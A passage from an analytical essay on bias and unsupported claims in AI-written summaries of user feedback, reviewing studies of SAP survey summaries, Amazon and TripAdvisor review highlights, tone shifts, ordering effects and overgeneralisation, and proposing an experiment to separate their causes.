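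Pruning a model, which means removing some of its parameters so that it needs less memory and computing power, can make its summaries less fair. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *Less Is More?*, pruned three models of one to eight billion parameters by several methods and applied four measures of fairness to their summaries of product reviews and political tweets. Removing more parameters generally made the summaries less fair, even when the usual measures showed little loss of quality. The pruning method mattered more than the sample texts used to decide which parameters to remove.

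They also proposed a method that removes parameters that respond weakly to the input but strongly affect the output. The results were mixed. In one review test with 40% of the parameters removed, it improved one fairness measure for Gemma by 0.219, compared with 0.027 for a leading rival method. For Llama 3, it worsened the same measure by 0.112, compared with 0.050 for the rival. Human judges ranked it first of five methods on the smallest model. It led the second method by about 30 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means it would win about 54% of direct comparisons.

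The two papers use "fairer" in different senses. The judges in the pruning study looked for the summary that better preserved the original distribution of opinions, which is closer to proportional coverage than to FairPO's standard. The same change could therefore make a summary fairer by one paper's definition and less fair by the other's.

### Hard cases

Imagine that a hundred people compliment a product and one person reports that it deleted their files. A summary proportional to the comments would give the report about 1% of its space. Polarity distance favours leaving it out altogether. If compliments score 1 and the report scores 0, the polarity of the comments is 0.99. A summary containing only praise is off by 0.01, and one with a sentence of praise and a sentence about the lost files is off by 0.49.

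Equal coverage gives the opposite result. If the compliments are all much alike, the two-sentence summary gets a perfect score, and the one that omits the lost files gets 0.5, the worst possible score for two groups. Zhang and colleagues suggest a compromise for cases in which each view only has to appear: set the tolerance *τ* to 0. Taken literally, this would not work, because no share can be less than zero, so a summary that omitted the view would still pass. A tolerance slightly above zero would work.

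The case for proportion is that readers tend to take the space given to an opinion as a sign of how common it is. If half of a summary covers one person's report of deleted files, they may think the product often deletes files. Proportional summaries are also easier to compare from quarter to quarter, and nobody has to decide which complaints are serious. If a model makes that decision, its severity ratings may differ from the company's and may change between runs.

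On the other hand, one case of lost data can matter more to a company than a hundred compliments, and a manager who never hears of it cannot investigate. The ratio of praise to complaints in voluntary feedback is also a poor guide to how users as a whole feel, so preserving it exactly has limited value. For serious faults, this seems the stronger argument. A summary can largely address both concerns by giving the number: "One of 101 commenters reported losing files; the others were complimentary." Readers then notice the fault and still learn that it was rare. Including the number would not improve the summary's polarity distance score, which measures the tone of a sentence and not the accuracy of its numbers.

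When a satisfied user lists a fault, it is unclear whether the comment should count as positive or negative. FairPO labelled Amazon reviews by their star ratings, so a five-star review that described a fault counted as positive. Lei and colleagues scored the tone of each sentence, so the same fault would probably count as negative. In SAP's tutorial survey, 63% of commenters were promoters, but only 32% of comments were positive in tone. The same summary could therefore appear to favour complaints under one labelling system and praise under the other.

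The same mismatch appears in customer support. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to assess customers' tone and estimate their satisfaction in 70,450 support conversations at an online fundraising company. The two measures disagreed in 44% of the conversations. The largest group of customers were satisfied but still reported a problem that the company could fix. In the 3,911 conversations that customers had rated, the satisfaction estimates correlated more strongly with the ratings than tone did (0.47 against 0.36). Neither correlation is very high, and Potteiger works for a company that sells this kind of analysis.

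A better model may not solve the problem, because the information is often missing from the comment. *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) tested how well GPT models could predict baseball fans' ratings of their day at the stadium from their written comments. The predictions were within one point on a scale of 0 to 10 for 83% to 86% of clearly positive comments, but for only 42% to 44% of those that mentioned problems such as long queues. The newer GPT-5.2 did no better overall than GPT-4.1. An earlier paper by the same researchers found that 86% of the large errors were predictions that were too low, mostly for fans who had complained about something but enjoyed the day. An organisation therefore needs users' own ratings to compare a summary with their satisfaction, because an estimate from the comments would carry over some of the bias that the comparison should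 detect.

Loop and colleagues note that product owners and developers are typically most interested in negative comments, since these sometimes point to possible improvements. For readers who want only the problems, an entirely negative summary may be right. The baseline is then the set of complaints, and over-weighting means giving one complaint too much space compared with the others, such as a paragraph on an icon that two people disliked and half a sentence on an error that ninety people encountered. A measure that only compares positive and negative comments would miss this.

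A manager who wants to know whether users like the product may misread a forwarded list of problems. A clear heading would prevent much of the confusion. For the tutorial survey, it could be "Problems and requests from 326 of 539 commenters", with the commenters' average quality score of 8.0 out of 10 beside it.

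## Why complaints gain space, and why some summaries favour praise

Loop and colleagues explain the tilt in SAP's first summaries in a single sentence. Written out as an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the comments are negative.
2. Complaints are specific, whereas praise is generic.
3. A language model gives more space to specific content than to generic content.
4. Complaints therefore take up a larger share of the summary than of the comments.

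SAP's surveys support the claims that most comments are negative and that complaints are more specific than praise. When the team sorted comments by topic, most of the praise often ended up under "General Feedback" because it did not fit anywhere else.

The conclusion depends on the model giving more space to specific content, which nobody at SAP tested. It does not require most of the comments to be negative. If complaints make up 60% of the comments and 60% of the summary, the summary is mostly negative but does not over-weight complaints. A large majority of complaints leaves little room for over-weighting. If 80% of the comments are complaints, their share of the summary can be at most 20 percentage points higher.

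A "specific" comment may make a point that no other comment makes, or it may contain a lot of detail, such as error codes and waiting times. Some evidence suggests that models readily drop detail. In *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash retold a short news article, then retold its own version, and so on for 100 steps, each time with an instruction to share the important parts. On average, about nine of the article's 26 facts survived. The main people and places tended to last, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared quickly. Survey comments don't go through 100 retellings, but most of the loss occurred within the first 20.

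A model summarising SAP's comments might similarly mention that users see errors but leave out the codes. The argument is therefore stronger if the model gives space to each distinct point, regardless of how detailed the point is.

### What the rival explanations predict

At least three other causes could make a summary too negative. The model may amplify the majority view, as Lei and colleagues found with older summarisers. It may favour negative content even when praise is just as detailed. Or the prompt's writer may have asked for problems, either directly or by mentioning that the summary is for a team deciding what to fix.

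A simple formula makes the predictions easier to compare:

complaints ÷ praise in the summary = *w* × (complaints ÷ praise in the comments)ᵏ

Here *w* is the extra weight each complaint receives, and *k* is the degree to which the model exaggerates whichever side is larger (majority amplification). If both equal 1, the summary matches the comments. Detailed complaints, a bias towards negative content and prompting for problems would each raise *w*. The table below uses *w* = 4, because SAP's complaints are about four times as long as its praise, and *k* = 2 purely for illustration.

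| Complaints as a share of the comments | Share of the summary if each complaint has four times the weight | Share of the summary if the model amplifies the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% | 94% |

The predictions differ widely when most comments are positive. Extra weight would give complaints half of the summary, while majority amplification would nearly remove them. When 80% of the comments are complaints, the predictions are identical, because multiplying a four-to-one ratio by four is the same as squaring it. The ratio in SAP's application survey was slightly more than four to one, so it would be impossible to tell which explanation was right even from exact measurements of a summary of those comments.

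To separate the three causes that raise *w*, someone would have to change the amount of detail or the prompt's wording and see whether the tilt went away. A set of mostly positive comments would not be enough to separate them.

At SAP, Loop and colleagues first asked for a general summary, so they probably did not ask for problems. They also found that telling the model who they were and why they needed the summary did not help. But their second prompt often produced positive and negative parts of nearly equal length. In the formula, this corresponds to *w* = 1 and a *k* close to 0, so about half the summary is praise, whatever the comments contain. Changing the prompt evidently outweighed much of what had favoured complaints before.

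### Amazon's review highlights

Shopping sites are a better place to look for the cause because most of their reviews are positive. In August 2023, Amazon began putting short AI-written summaries of customer reviews on its product pages. By December, Bloomberg Law's *Amazon's AI Product Reviews Seen Exaggerating Negative Feedback* (2023) had reported that some of these summaries overstated criticism, which annoyed sellers.

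PYMNTS's *Amazon Merchants Give Low Marks to AI-Powered Review Highlights*, which recounts Bloomberg's findings, gives the example of a board game with an average rating of 4.7 stars. The game's three-sentence summary mentioned "mixed opinions on ease of use", although only 1% of reviews criticised it on that point. Jon Elder, who advises Amazon sellers, objected that the model could present a handful of negative reviews as "a consistent theme".

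Majority amplification would reduce the space given to rare complaints, so a complaint made in 1% of a popular game's reviews should have disappeared from the summary. If it took up even a tenth of the summary, each review that made it had about eleven times the weight of each other review.

However, the wording may be more defensible than it looks. If only 2% of reviewers mentioned ease of use and half of them were critical, opinions on ease of use were mixed. The summary's fault would be raising a subject that few reviewers mentioned. Amazon built the summaries to highlight product features and customer sentiment that reviews frequently mention. A system that first picks features and then reports the range of opinion on each could make a few complaints a visible part of the summary without any general bias towards negative comments.

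The examples are also biased because they come from sellers, who lose money when a summary is too harsh and have no reason to complain when it is too kind. Bloomberg's reporters looked at dozens of summaries and found them inconsistent, with only some drawing attention to criticism. The board game example shows that a rare complaint can appear in a summary even when most reviews are positive, but not how often this happens. Amazon said at the time that it was refining the system, so the 2023 examples may not reflect what shoppers see now.

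The explanations can both be true, since Li and colleagues found, in more systematic tests, both a slight tilt towards negative reviews and a tilt towards the majority. These tilts would partly cancel out on products with mostly positive reviews but reinforce each other on SAP's comments.

### Hotel summaries on TripAdvisor

AI summaries on the travel site TripAdvisor seem to favour praise. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared the site's summaries of 905 hotels in 21 American cities with 96,630 customer reviews written between November 2024 and October 2025. On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment was 0.94 in the summaries and 0.71 in the reviews.

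The gap of 0.23 varied between hotels, peaking at around 0.45 for those rated between 2.5 and 3 stars and falling towards zero at 5 stars. It was also larger for hotels with few reviews. Quan and Shen suggest that training models to be helpful and safe makes their writing positive by default, and that models revert to this default when reviews contain little information. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, cites three earlier papers on the tendency of model-written text to be more positive than human writing.

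If the gap is real, several explanations fit it poorly. Extra weight for complaints would have made the summaries more negative than the reviews. Majority amplification could explain overly positive summaries of good hotels, but it would not make the gap largest for hotels with poor ratings, where praise has at most a small majority.

But the measure may have created much of the gap. Quan and Shen used VADER, a program that looks up the words of a text in a list, adds up their positive and negative scores, and converts the total *s* as follows:

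score = *s* ÷ √(*s*² + 15)

A text with *s* = 4 scores 0.72. A text three times as long in the same tone has *s* = 12 and scores 0.95. The score therefore depends on the amount of praise as well as how favourable the text is.

A more serious problem arises when one compares a summary's score with the average score of many reviews. Suppose a hotel has eight reviews, each with *s* = 12 if it is positive and *s* = −12 if it is negative. A summary gives each review one short phrase, which adds 2 to the total for a positive review and subtracts 2 for a negative one. This summary is exactly proportional, yet VADER usually scores it as more positive than the reviews:

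| Positive reviews out of eight | Average score of the reviews | Score of the proportional summary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.95 | +0.24 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.90 | +0.42 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.72 | +0.48 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gap arises because one negative review lowers the average sharply, while one negative phrase hardly lowers the score of a summary full of praise. When seven of the eight reviews are positive, the figures almost match the averages Quan and Shen found. As in their results, the example also shows hardly any gap for the best hotels and a large one for hotels with mixed reviews.

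Real reviews vary much more than this, but the example shows that the gap cannot establish that TripAdvisor's summaries are unfair, though they may be. Quan and Shen list their reliance on VADER among the study's limitations. The formula less easily explains their finding about hotels with few reviews, so there may still be some real tilt towards praise. Scoring each sentence separately and then averaging, as Lei and colleagues did, would avoid most of the problem.

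SAP's explanation could still hold even if summaries of TripAdvisor reviews do favour praise. Hotel guests often praise particular things, such as the breakfast or the location, so praise and complaints may differ less in how specific they are. If summaries give more space to specific content in both cases, they could favour complaints at SAP but neither side, or even praise, on TripAdvisor.

A summary can also become skewed when the system selects which comments to summarise. On Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, the AI system that summarises discussions tended to select positive posts, and its summaries were even more positive than those posts. SAP's first prompt asked for a summary of all the comments, so this kind of selection should not have affected the result. A company with too many comments for one prompt would need to check how its software chooses among them.

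### Whether models favour bad news

The best-known evidence that a model is itself biased towards negative content comes from *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023). The study used a method from psychology that resembles the game of telephone. ChatGPT summarised a story, then its own summary, then that second summary, while the researchers tracked which details survived. They ran this chain five times for each of five experiments.

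One story, about a girl flying to Australia, included negative details, such as a seat near a man with a nasty cold, and positive ones, such as a move to business class. ChatGPT kept negative details at a rate about 12 percentage points higher than positive ones. The story also contained ambiguous events, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be either help or theft. When ChatGPT resolved the ambiguity, it mostly chose the unfavourable reading.

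Another experiment used a report on running shoes, which is closer to customer feedback. The report included threats (the straps could cause sprained ankles), milder criticism (the fabric might smell) and neutral facts about how the company customises the shoe. ChatGPT strongly favoured the threats. With the threats left out, it kept criticism slightly more often than neutral facts, by about 7 percentage points. This does not show that ChatGPT would favour criticism over praise, because the comparison was with neutral facts. The report was also meant to help a friend who wanted to buy the shoes, so a sensible adviser would mention the risk of injury.

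Most of the change happened in the first summary, so the effect did not depend on repetition. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute it to the training text, because people tend to remember and pass on bad news. Their experiment comes closer to isolating a preference for negative content than SAP's experience does, because a cold neighbour and a better seat are both specific events. However, they tested only the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, did not vary the prompt, and used a single story to compare positive with negative details. They thought it plausible that later models would have the same preferences, but noted that newer training methods might change them.

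Newer results mostly show the opposite. In one experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote several versions of a social media post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each expressing a different emotion. Gemini 3.0 Flash retold the posts, and another model rated the tone of each text from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). After 100 retellings, the angry post had risen from 1.28 to 2.24, and a post expressing disgust from 1.01 to 4.09. The joyful one had barely changed, from 7.00 to 6.81. Scores at the ends of a scale can only move inwards, but that alone would not explain why the negative posts moved so much further than the joyful one.

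Changing the instruction once also altered the tone more than 100 retellings had. In the retelling steps, the model was writing for another AI system, and the anxious post was still recognisably anxious in 96% of chains after 100 steps. When Ghafouri and Ferrara then asked the model to share the text with a human reader, the figure fell to 27%, and more than half of the texts now expressed hope. This supports the idea that prompts can tilt the tone, although this one tilted it towards optimism.

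In a related test with posts of varying emotional intensity, however, one excited post with the words "thrilled" and "terrified" went from clearly positive to slightly negative. The model seems to have muted strong feelings in general, which often, but not always, made negative texts more positive.

In a third experiment, which bears more directly on competition for space, Ghafouri and Ferrara gave the model texts containing four arguments about a policy, two for and two against. Each side had one weak argument and one strong one, meaning one that comes readily to people's minds and seems relevant to them. After 100 retellings, 25% of the key ideas in strong arguments remained, compared with 14% in weak ones. The share was almost the same for arguments supporting the policy (19%) and opposing it (20%). When the model retold each argument alone, the advantage of strong arguments largely disappeared.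 If the same happens with feedback, a striking complaint could crowd out vague praise that the model would have kept in a text without complaints. The experiment supports SAP's explanation only indirectly, though, because a strong argument is not necessarily a specific one.

News summaries show the same softening in a much larger sample. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, examined 41,331 summaries by the AI features of three web browsers. The summaries were more neutral than the original for 34.8% of negative articles, and more negative than the original for 8.8% of neutral articles. They toned down anger for 56.1% of angry articles and introduced it for 2.3% of the others.

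These studies used different texts and prompts, so they are not strict replications of Acerbi and Stubbersfield's work, but they make it unsafe to assume that a 2026 model favours bad news because a 2023 model did. A summary can also soften complaints and still give them too much space. It might turn "This search function is useless and I hate it" into "Some users find search difficult", and do the same for nine other complaints, while giving all the praise one sentence. That summary would score as mild on a measure of tone, even though most of its statements would be complaints.

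### Changes of tone in product reviews

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often summaries change the sentiment of their source. Each summary covered a single Amazon review or news interview. A model labelled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 26.42% of cases.

An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), gives a lower figure of 21.86%. The later figure is higher because the researchers added two models during peer review, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which changed the sentiment more often than most of the original four. Both figures average over reviews and interviews. For Amazon reviews alone, the six-model average is about 22%.

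Some of these changes may be labelling errors. The labelling model, GPT-4o-mini, matched customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 test reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of the reviews and, independently, 8% of the summaries, about 15% of pairs would seem to have changed even if every summary had kept the original tone. Three of the four original models had published rates of change between 14.5% and 16.0% on the Amazon reviews. The labeller probably makes many of the same mistakes on a review and its summary, which would mean fewer false changes, but the true rates could still be well below the published ones.

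The most common change in the Amazon summaries was from positive to neutral. Alessa and colleagues take this as a sign that models downplay praise, but their percentages are shares of all summaries, so the change could be common simply because many of the reviews were positive to begin with.

In 7.6% of all GPT-3.5's Amazon summaries, a positive review became neutral or negative, and in 5.3%, a negative review became neutral or positive. If 700 of the 1,000 reviews were positive and 150 were negative, GPT-3.5 would have made 76 of the positive reviews less positive (11%) and 53 of the negative ones less negative (35%). It would have softened criticism at about three times the rate it dulled praise. The two rates would be equal only if positive reviews outnumbered negative ones by about 1.4 to one. Amazon reviews typically lean further towards praise than that, so these results may well show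 a tendency to soften criticism.

Even with the right base rates, the study would provide little evidence about majority amplification, because each summary covered one person's review. The reviews were also much longer than a typical SAP comment, which is a sentence or two. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that they had chosen the 1,000 longest reviews within their limit, with an average of about 2,180 tokens.

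The researchers also tested whether a change of tone affects buyers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The paper describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

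The researchers chose extreme examples, in which a summary had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* adds that participants chose between two manufacturers, so the 52% for original reviews was close to chance. The experiment is good evidence that a misleadingly positive summary can influence a choice, but it does not show that AI summaries in general raise sales by this much. Across the four original models, only about 4% of Amazon summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

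### The order of the comments

A comment may also gain space because of where it appears in the prompt. DeYoung and colleagues found that older models reacted too much to the order of reviews, and Alessa and colleagues looked for a similar effect within single texts. They divided each source into three equal parts and used a program to score how similar in meaning each part was to the summary. They counted a summary as favouring the beginning if the first part scored more than 0.05 higher than the middle.

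By this measure, 10.12% of summaries in the published version favoured the beginning, up from 5.94% in the earlier one. The two added models again account for the increase. On Amazon reviews, the original four models had rates of 5.4% to 7.6%, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3-4B and 23.7% for Gemma-3-27B.

Some of this may be reasonable, since people often open a review with their main point. But order also affected tone. When the researchers shuffled the sentences of each review, the rate of changed sentiment for one Llama model rose from 14.5% to 21.2%. Telling the same model to be unbiased and to cover every part of the text left that rate close to the original 14.5%, at 15.2%, and more than tripled the share of summaries that favoured the beginning, from 7.0% to 22.9%.

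An effect of position can favour either complaints or praise, depending on the order of the comments. After an outage produces a burst of complaints, the model may give them too much space if the newest comments are listed first, and too little if the list starts with comments from before the outage. A company could detect this effect without knowing how the model works by shuffling the comments several times and comparing the summaries.

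### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out why complaints gain space, researchers would need to vary the share of complaints while keeping complaints and praise equally long and detailed. They could write comments in matched pairs, such as "Search takes ten seconds to find an invoice" and "Search finds an invoice in under a second". Each set would contain 100 comments, of which 20, 50 or 80 were complaints, with the same proportion of distinct points among the complaints as among the praise.

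With this material, SAP's explanation predicts that summaries will favour neither praise nor complaints, because the two are equally detailed and varied. Majority amplification predicts too much praise when 20 comments are complaints and too many complaints when 80 are. A preference for negative content predicts too many complaints in all three cases.

Two further changes would test the remaining explanations. The researchers could make the praise vague while leaving the complaints detailed, as at SAP, and then do the reverse. If detail drives the tilt, vague complaints should lose space to detailed praise. They could also repeat every condition with a prompt that asks for problems. Since several causes may operate at once, they could estimate them together by taking logarithms of the earlier formula and dividing the extra weight into parts:

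log(complaints ÷ praise in the summary) = *a* + *k* × log(complaints ÷ praise in the comments) + *d* × detail + *p* × prompt

"Detail" is 1 when only the complaints are detailed, 0 when both sides are equal, and −1 when only the praise is detailed. "Prompt" is 1 if the prompt includes a request for problems and 0 otherwise. A positive *a* would indicate that the model itself favours negative content, and a negative *a* that it favours praise. A *k* above 1 would indicate majority amplification. *d* and *p* would show how much the detail and the prompt contribute. The researchers should count statements and words as well as score the tone, for the reasons illustrated by the hotel study. They should also pool the summaries within each condition so that one with no praise does not produce an infinite ratio.

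Three shares of complaints, three levels of detail and two prompts make 18 conditions. With 20 sets of comments per condition and five random orders of each set, a model would write 1,800 summaries. At about 30 tokens per comment, it would read roughly 5.4 million tokens, a modest amount for a research project. The results could differ between models, so the experiment should include several. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) ran the same retelling experiments on six models from three companies.

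Matched comments are somewhat artificial, because hardly anyone writes to report that an error message did not appear. The researchers would also need people to check that the praise is as detailed as the complaints. But the answer would help a company decide what to do. If detail causes the tilt, SAP could reduce it by asking users what exactly they like. If the model favours negative content regardless of detail, SAP would have to change the model or the prompt.

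## Kinds of unsupported claim and what causes them

A summary can divide its space fairly between praise and complaints and still contain claims that the comments don't support. The SAP team blamed unclear guidance for such claims. That may be part of the explanation, but researchers have found other likely causes, which produce different kinds of error. People often call all of these errors hallucinations, which makes it harder to see why each one happens.

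### Five errors from ten comments

Suppose ten people comment on an app for claiming expenses:

1. "Easy to use."
2. "Very easy to use, love it."
3. "Easy once you know where things are."
4. "Hard to use on my phone."
5. "I find it hard to use."
6. "Hard to use, too many menus."
7. "Search is slow."
8. "The May update moved the export button."
9. "Please add a calendar view."
10. "I expected the update to delete my drafts, but it didn't."

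A model could go wrong with these comments in at least five ways:

| Error | Claim in the summary | What the comments contain |
|---|---|---|
| Invented claim | "Some users asked for more training." | Nobody mentions training |
| One remark generalised | "Users want a calendar view." | One request (comment 9) |
| Wrong quantity word | "Most users find the app hard to use." | Three such complaints among ten comments |
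| Merged comments | "Search has been slow since the May update." | Comments 7 and 8, neither of which connects the two |
| Reversed meaning | "One user lost drafts in the update." | Comment 10, which denies it |

Only the claim about training has no source at all, so a manager who searched the comments could easily miss the other four errors.

"Users want a calendar view" is a borderline case, because "users" alone doesn't specify how many people. It could mean "some users", but many readers would take it to describe a common request. "Most users" has no defensible reading, because three out of ten is not a majority.

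A summary should often combine comments. For example, "Commenters mentioned slow search and a relocated export button" would be accurate. The merged claim in the table is wrong because it adds a connection between the two, which could lead a developer to look through the May update for a fault that existed before it.

A reversal can come from a missed "didn't", as with the drafts, or from a guess about how people must have felt. *Lost in translation* (King and Hopson, 2026) asked four chatbots about the experiences of hospital patients in England. Microsoft's Copilot listed "feeling safe" among what patients appreciated. The official analysis of patients' written comments, however, placed references to safety under areas for improvement. Some patients had felt unsafe because of disruptive people on their ward.

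### True sentences that contradict each other

When a summary states that many people found a product easy to use and later that many did not, as at SAP, both claims may be supported. If each of the first six comments above had about a hundred others like it, about 300 comments would support each claim. Strictly speaking, the claims would also be consistent, because "many" does not mean a majority. If both claims used "most", both could be true only if some people held both views.

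The two sentences mislead because they leave out how many people held each view and who those people were. For instance, both would still be true if nearly all the difficulty arose on phones, but redesigning the desktop version would then achieve little. Checking each sentence against the comments would not reveal either omission. "Of 600 people who mentioned ease of use, half found the app hard to use, mostly on phones" would supply both missing details.

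### Requests for topics that nobody mentioned

Organisations often want every report to have the same headings, such as price, reliability and support, whether or not users mentioned them all. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested what models do when asked about a topic that the source doesn't cover.

Belem and colleagues used artificial news articles and conversations of about 750 words each, which other researchers had generated from lists of specific points. They grouped the documents into sets of two, three, four, five or ten, with 500 sets of each size, and asked five models to list in bullet points everything the documents contained about a given subtopic. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then checked the summaries automatically by comparing each bullet point with the original list.

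For the missing-topic test, the researchers took 250 samples and asked the models to summarize a subtopic that fitted the general theme but did not appear in the documents. They told the models to answer "No insights found" if nothing was relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary for 79% of the conversation samples, and GPT-4o wrote one in up to 44% of cases. Llama 3.1 70B did best, but wrote a summary for 29% of the news samples. The models generally made this mistake more often when they were given more documents.

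These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at declining to summarise a topic that the feedback doesn't cover. A summary of such a topic may contain true statements under the wrong heading. For example, a model asked about price might report real comments about how hard it was to get a licence. That would be a smaller failure than inventing complaints about price, but a manager who read only the heading could still draw the wrong conclusion.

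### More documents, and the 75% figure

When the documents did cover the requested subtopic, on average at least 20% of the bullet points about news and 52% of those about conversations matched nothing on the list. The highest rates were 45% and 75%, respectively. Going from two documents to ten changed the rate by no more than about five percentage points for most models, and by up to ten for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The share of relevant points that the summaries included fell much more clearly. So, up to ten documents, adding more seems to cause omissions more than false claims.

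Belem and colleagues describe all unmatched bullet points as hallucinated, so their figure of up to 75% hallucinated content includes true statements that were off topic, repetitive or too general to be useful. They also examined more than 700 bullet points by hand, all from summaries of two documents. In the news summaries, fabrication accounted for only 0% to 9% of each model's errors, and misrepresented details accounted for 9% to 37%. These misrepresentations included cases in which a model turned one person's opinion into a general claim.

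In ordinary news summaries, these two categories together made up about 40% of Qwen 2's errors, the highest share of any model, and about 20% of each other model's. Even at the highest error rate for news, 45%, roughly 18% of Qwen 2's bullet points and around 9% of the other models' would be unsupported in the sense used here. These estimates are rough because they combine hand-checked errors with automatic scores. The figures for conversations are harder to interpret because Belem and colleagues counted partial matches as correct, and that choice changed the figures by about 30%.

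Ten of these documents contain about 7,500 words, roughly as many as 350 comments from SAP's tutorial survey. That is a realistic amount of text for user feedback, but it would normally come from many more people. The documents also contained no contradictory points, whereas users often contradict each other. The experiment is better evidence about missing topics, which can occur with any kind of text, than about how well a model judges how many people hold an opinion.

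### Too few comments for the report requested

Zhang, Lindsay and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Actionable Course Evaluation Student Feedback to Lecturers*, collected 742 student responses about 75 computer science courses at Aalborg University in Denmark, some with very little feedback. They used Llama 2, a small open model with seven billion parameters. For each course, the model summarised the responses and then turned its own summary into "actionable feedback" for the lecturer.

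Three people rated the results as largely factual. However, the model wrote about the same amount for every course, and seven of the courses had only one respondent. For these, it added feedback that the student had not given. The additions were mostly harmless, but a lecturer would have had no reason to doubt that they came from a student.

Length was probably not the only cause, because the initial summaries seemed accurate and most of the additions appeared after the request for advice. Advice usually goes beyond the comments, since a student who calls the workload heavy has not necessarily proposed a remedy. One of the published examples reads, "Students found the workload excessive, suggesting a reduction in assignments or more breaks." It is unclear from this whether the students or the model suggested the breaks. The prompt's instruction to keep the feedback factual evidently wasn't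 enough to prevent such additions.

The model also misreported disagreement, even when it had only two comments to summarize. If one student liked online teaching and the other did not, it would pick one view and write that all students liked online teaching. This error combines a wrong quantity word ("all") with the omission of the dissenting student.

Belem and colleagues found some indirect evidence that longer summaries contain more errors. Bullet points near the end of a summary were less likely to be correct than earlier ones, as one would expect if a model ran out of good material and kept writing. (The first three positions showed the opposite pattern, because models often opened with general remarks.) But keeping just the first five bullet points improved a combined score for accuracy and completeness by only 2.5 percentage points at most.

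A follow-up study at Aalborg, *Scaling Course Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lindsay and colleagues, 2025), summarised evaluations of 116 courses from another department. It used Qwen2.5, a newer model of the same size, with a prompt that specified headings such as "Academic Remarks", "Well-being Remarks" and "Harassment" and told the model to write "N/A" where data was missing. This time the model indicated when it had too little information. In all three published examples, it wrote "N/A" under "Harassment", where it might otherwise have made something up.

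Letting the model leave a section blank seems a sensible precaution, but the follow-up can't show how much it helped, because the researchers changed the model and the data as well as the prompt, and asked for suggestions differently. They checked the results informally against meeting minutes, course summaries and the study board chair's recollections. Belem and colleagues also gave their models the option to report nothing, but GPT-3.5 Turbo usually didn't use it.

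A cleaner test would be to give one model the same five comments and ask for summaries of 50, 200 and 400 words, each with and without advice. If unsupported claims increased with length even without a request for advice, length would be a separate cause.

### Knowledge from outside the comments

Language models learn from their training text what people typically complain about. When the comments lack information, a model might add a complaint that is common elsewhere, such as that business software is hard to learn.

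King and Hopson found errors of this type when they put three questions to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Copilot in June 2026. Two of the questions were explicitly about the results of the 2024 NHS Adult Inpatient Survey. In answer to one of these, Copilot reported that patients who did not speak English as a first language received poorer explanations and were less involved in decisions, but the survey had no question about first language. Copilot also described difficulty getting appointments with family doctors after leaving hospital, which neither the survey questions nor the analysis of written comments covered.

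Both claims are plausible. King and Hopson suggest that the one about language drew on broader narratives about inequality in health care, but they could not trace its source. The chatbots also used web pages, and Copilot cited no sources for either answer, so the claims could have come from its training, a page about another survey, or an inference about this one. Two of the chatbots repeated an incorrect figure from a secondary summary of the survey, so some errors did come from an outside source.

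Copilot also put several statements in quotation marks as if patients had written them. King and Hopson could not match the wording to any comment in the source material, and concluded that Copilot had generated the quotations from themes in the official analysis. A made-up quotation is worse than an inaccurate paraphrase because people treat quotations as direct evidence.

The chatbots had mostly worked from published reports, as the patients' original comments were not public. A model at SAP has the comments in its prompt, which leaves fewer gaps to fill and gives it real sentences to quote. Its training data could still affect its summaries, especially when a comment is as short as "Navigation!" and its meaning is unclear. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing summaries of the same comments under a well-known product's name and an invented one. If complaints that were absent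 from the comments appeared only in the summaries for the well-known product, the model's training data would be the likely source.

### A habit of generalising

Models also turn limited findings into broad ones even when they have all the information they need. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They collected the last summaries in March 2025.

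A conclusion counted as broad if it had at least one of three features: a generic statement, which describes a whole category without any quantity ("parental warmth is protective"); the present tense, which suggests that a result holds beyond the people studied; or a recommendation to act. A summary counted as over-generalised if it contained a broad conclusion and the original did not.

Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts in the study had broad conclusions, but most models' summaries had them much more often. The last column shows the results when the prompt included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

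| Text | Broad conclusions, plain request | Broad conclusions, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

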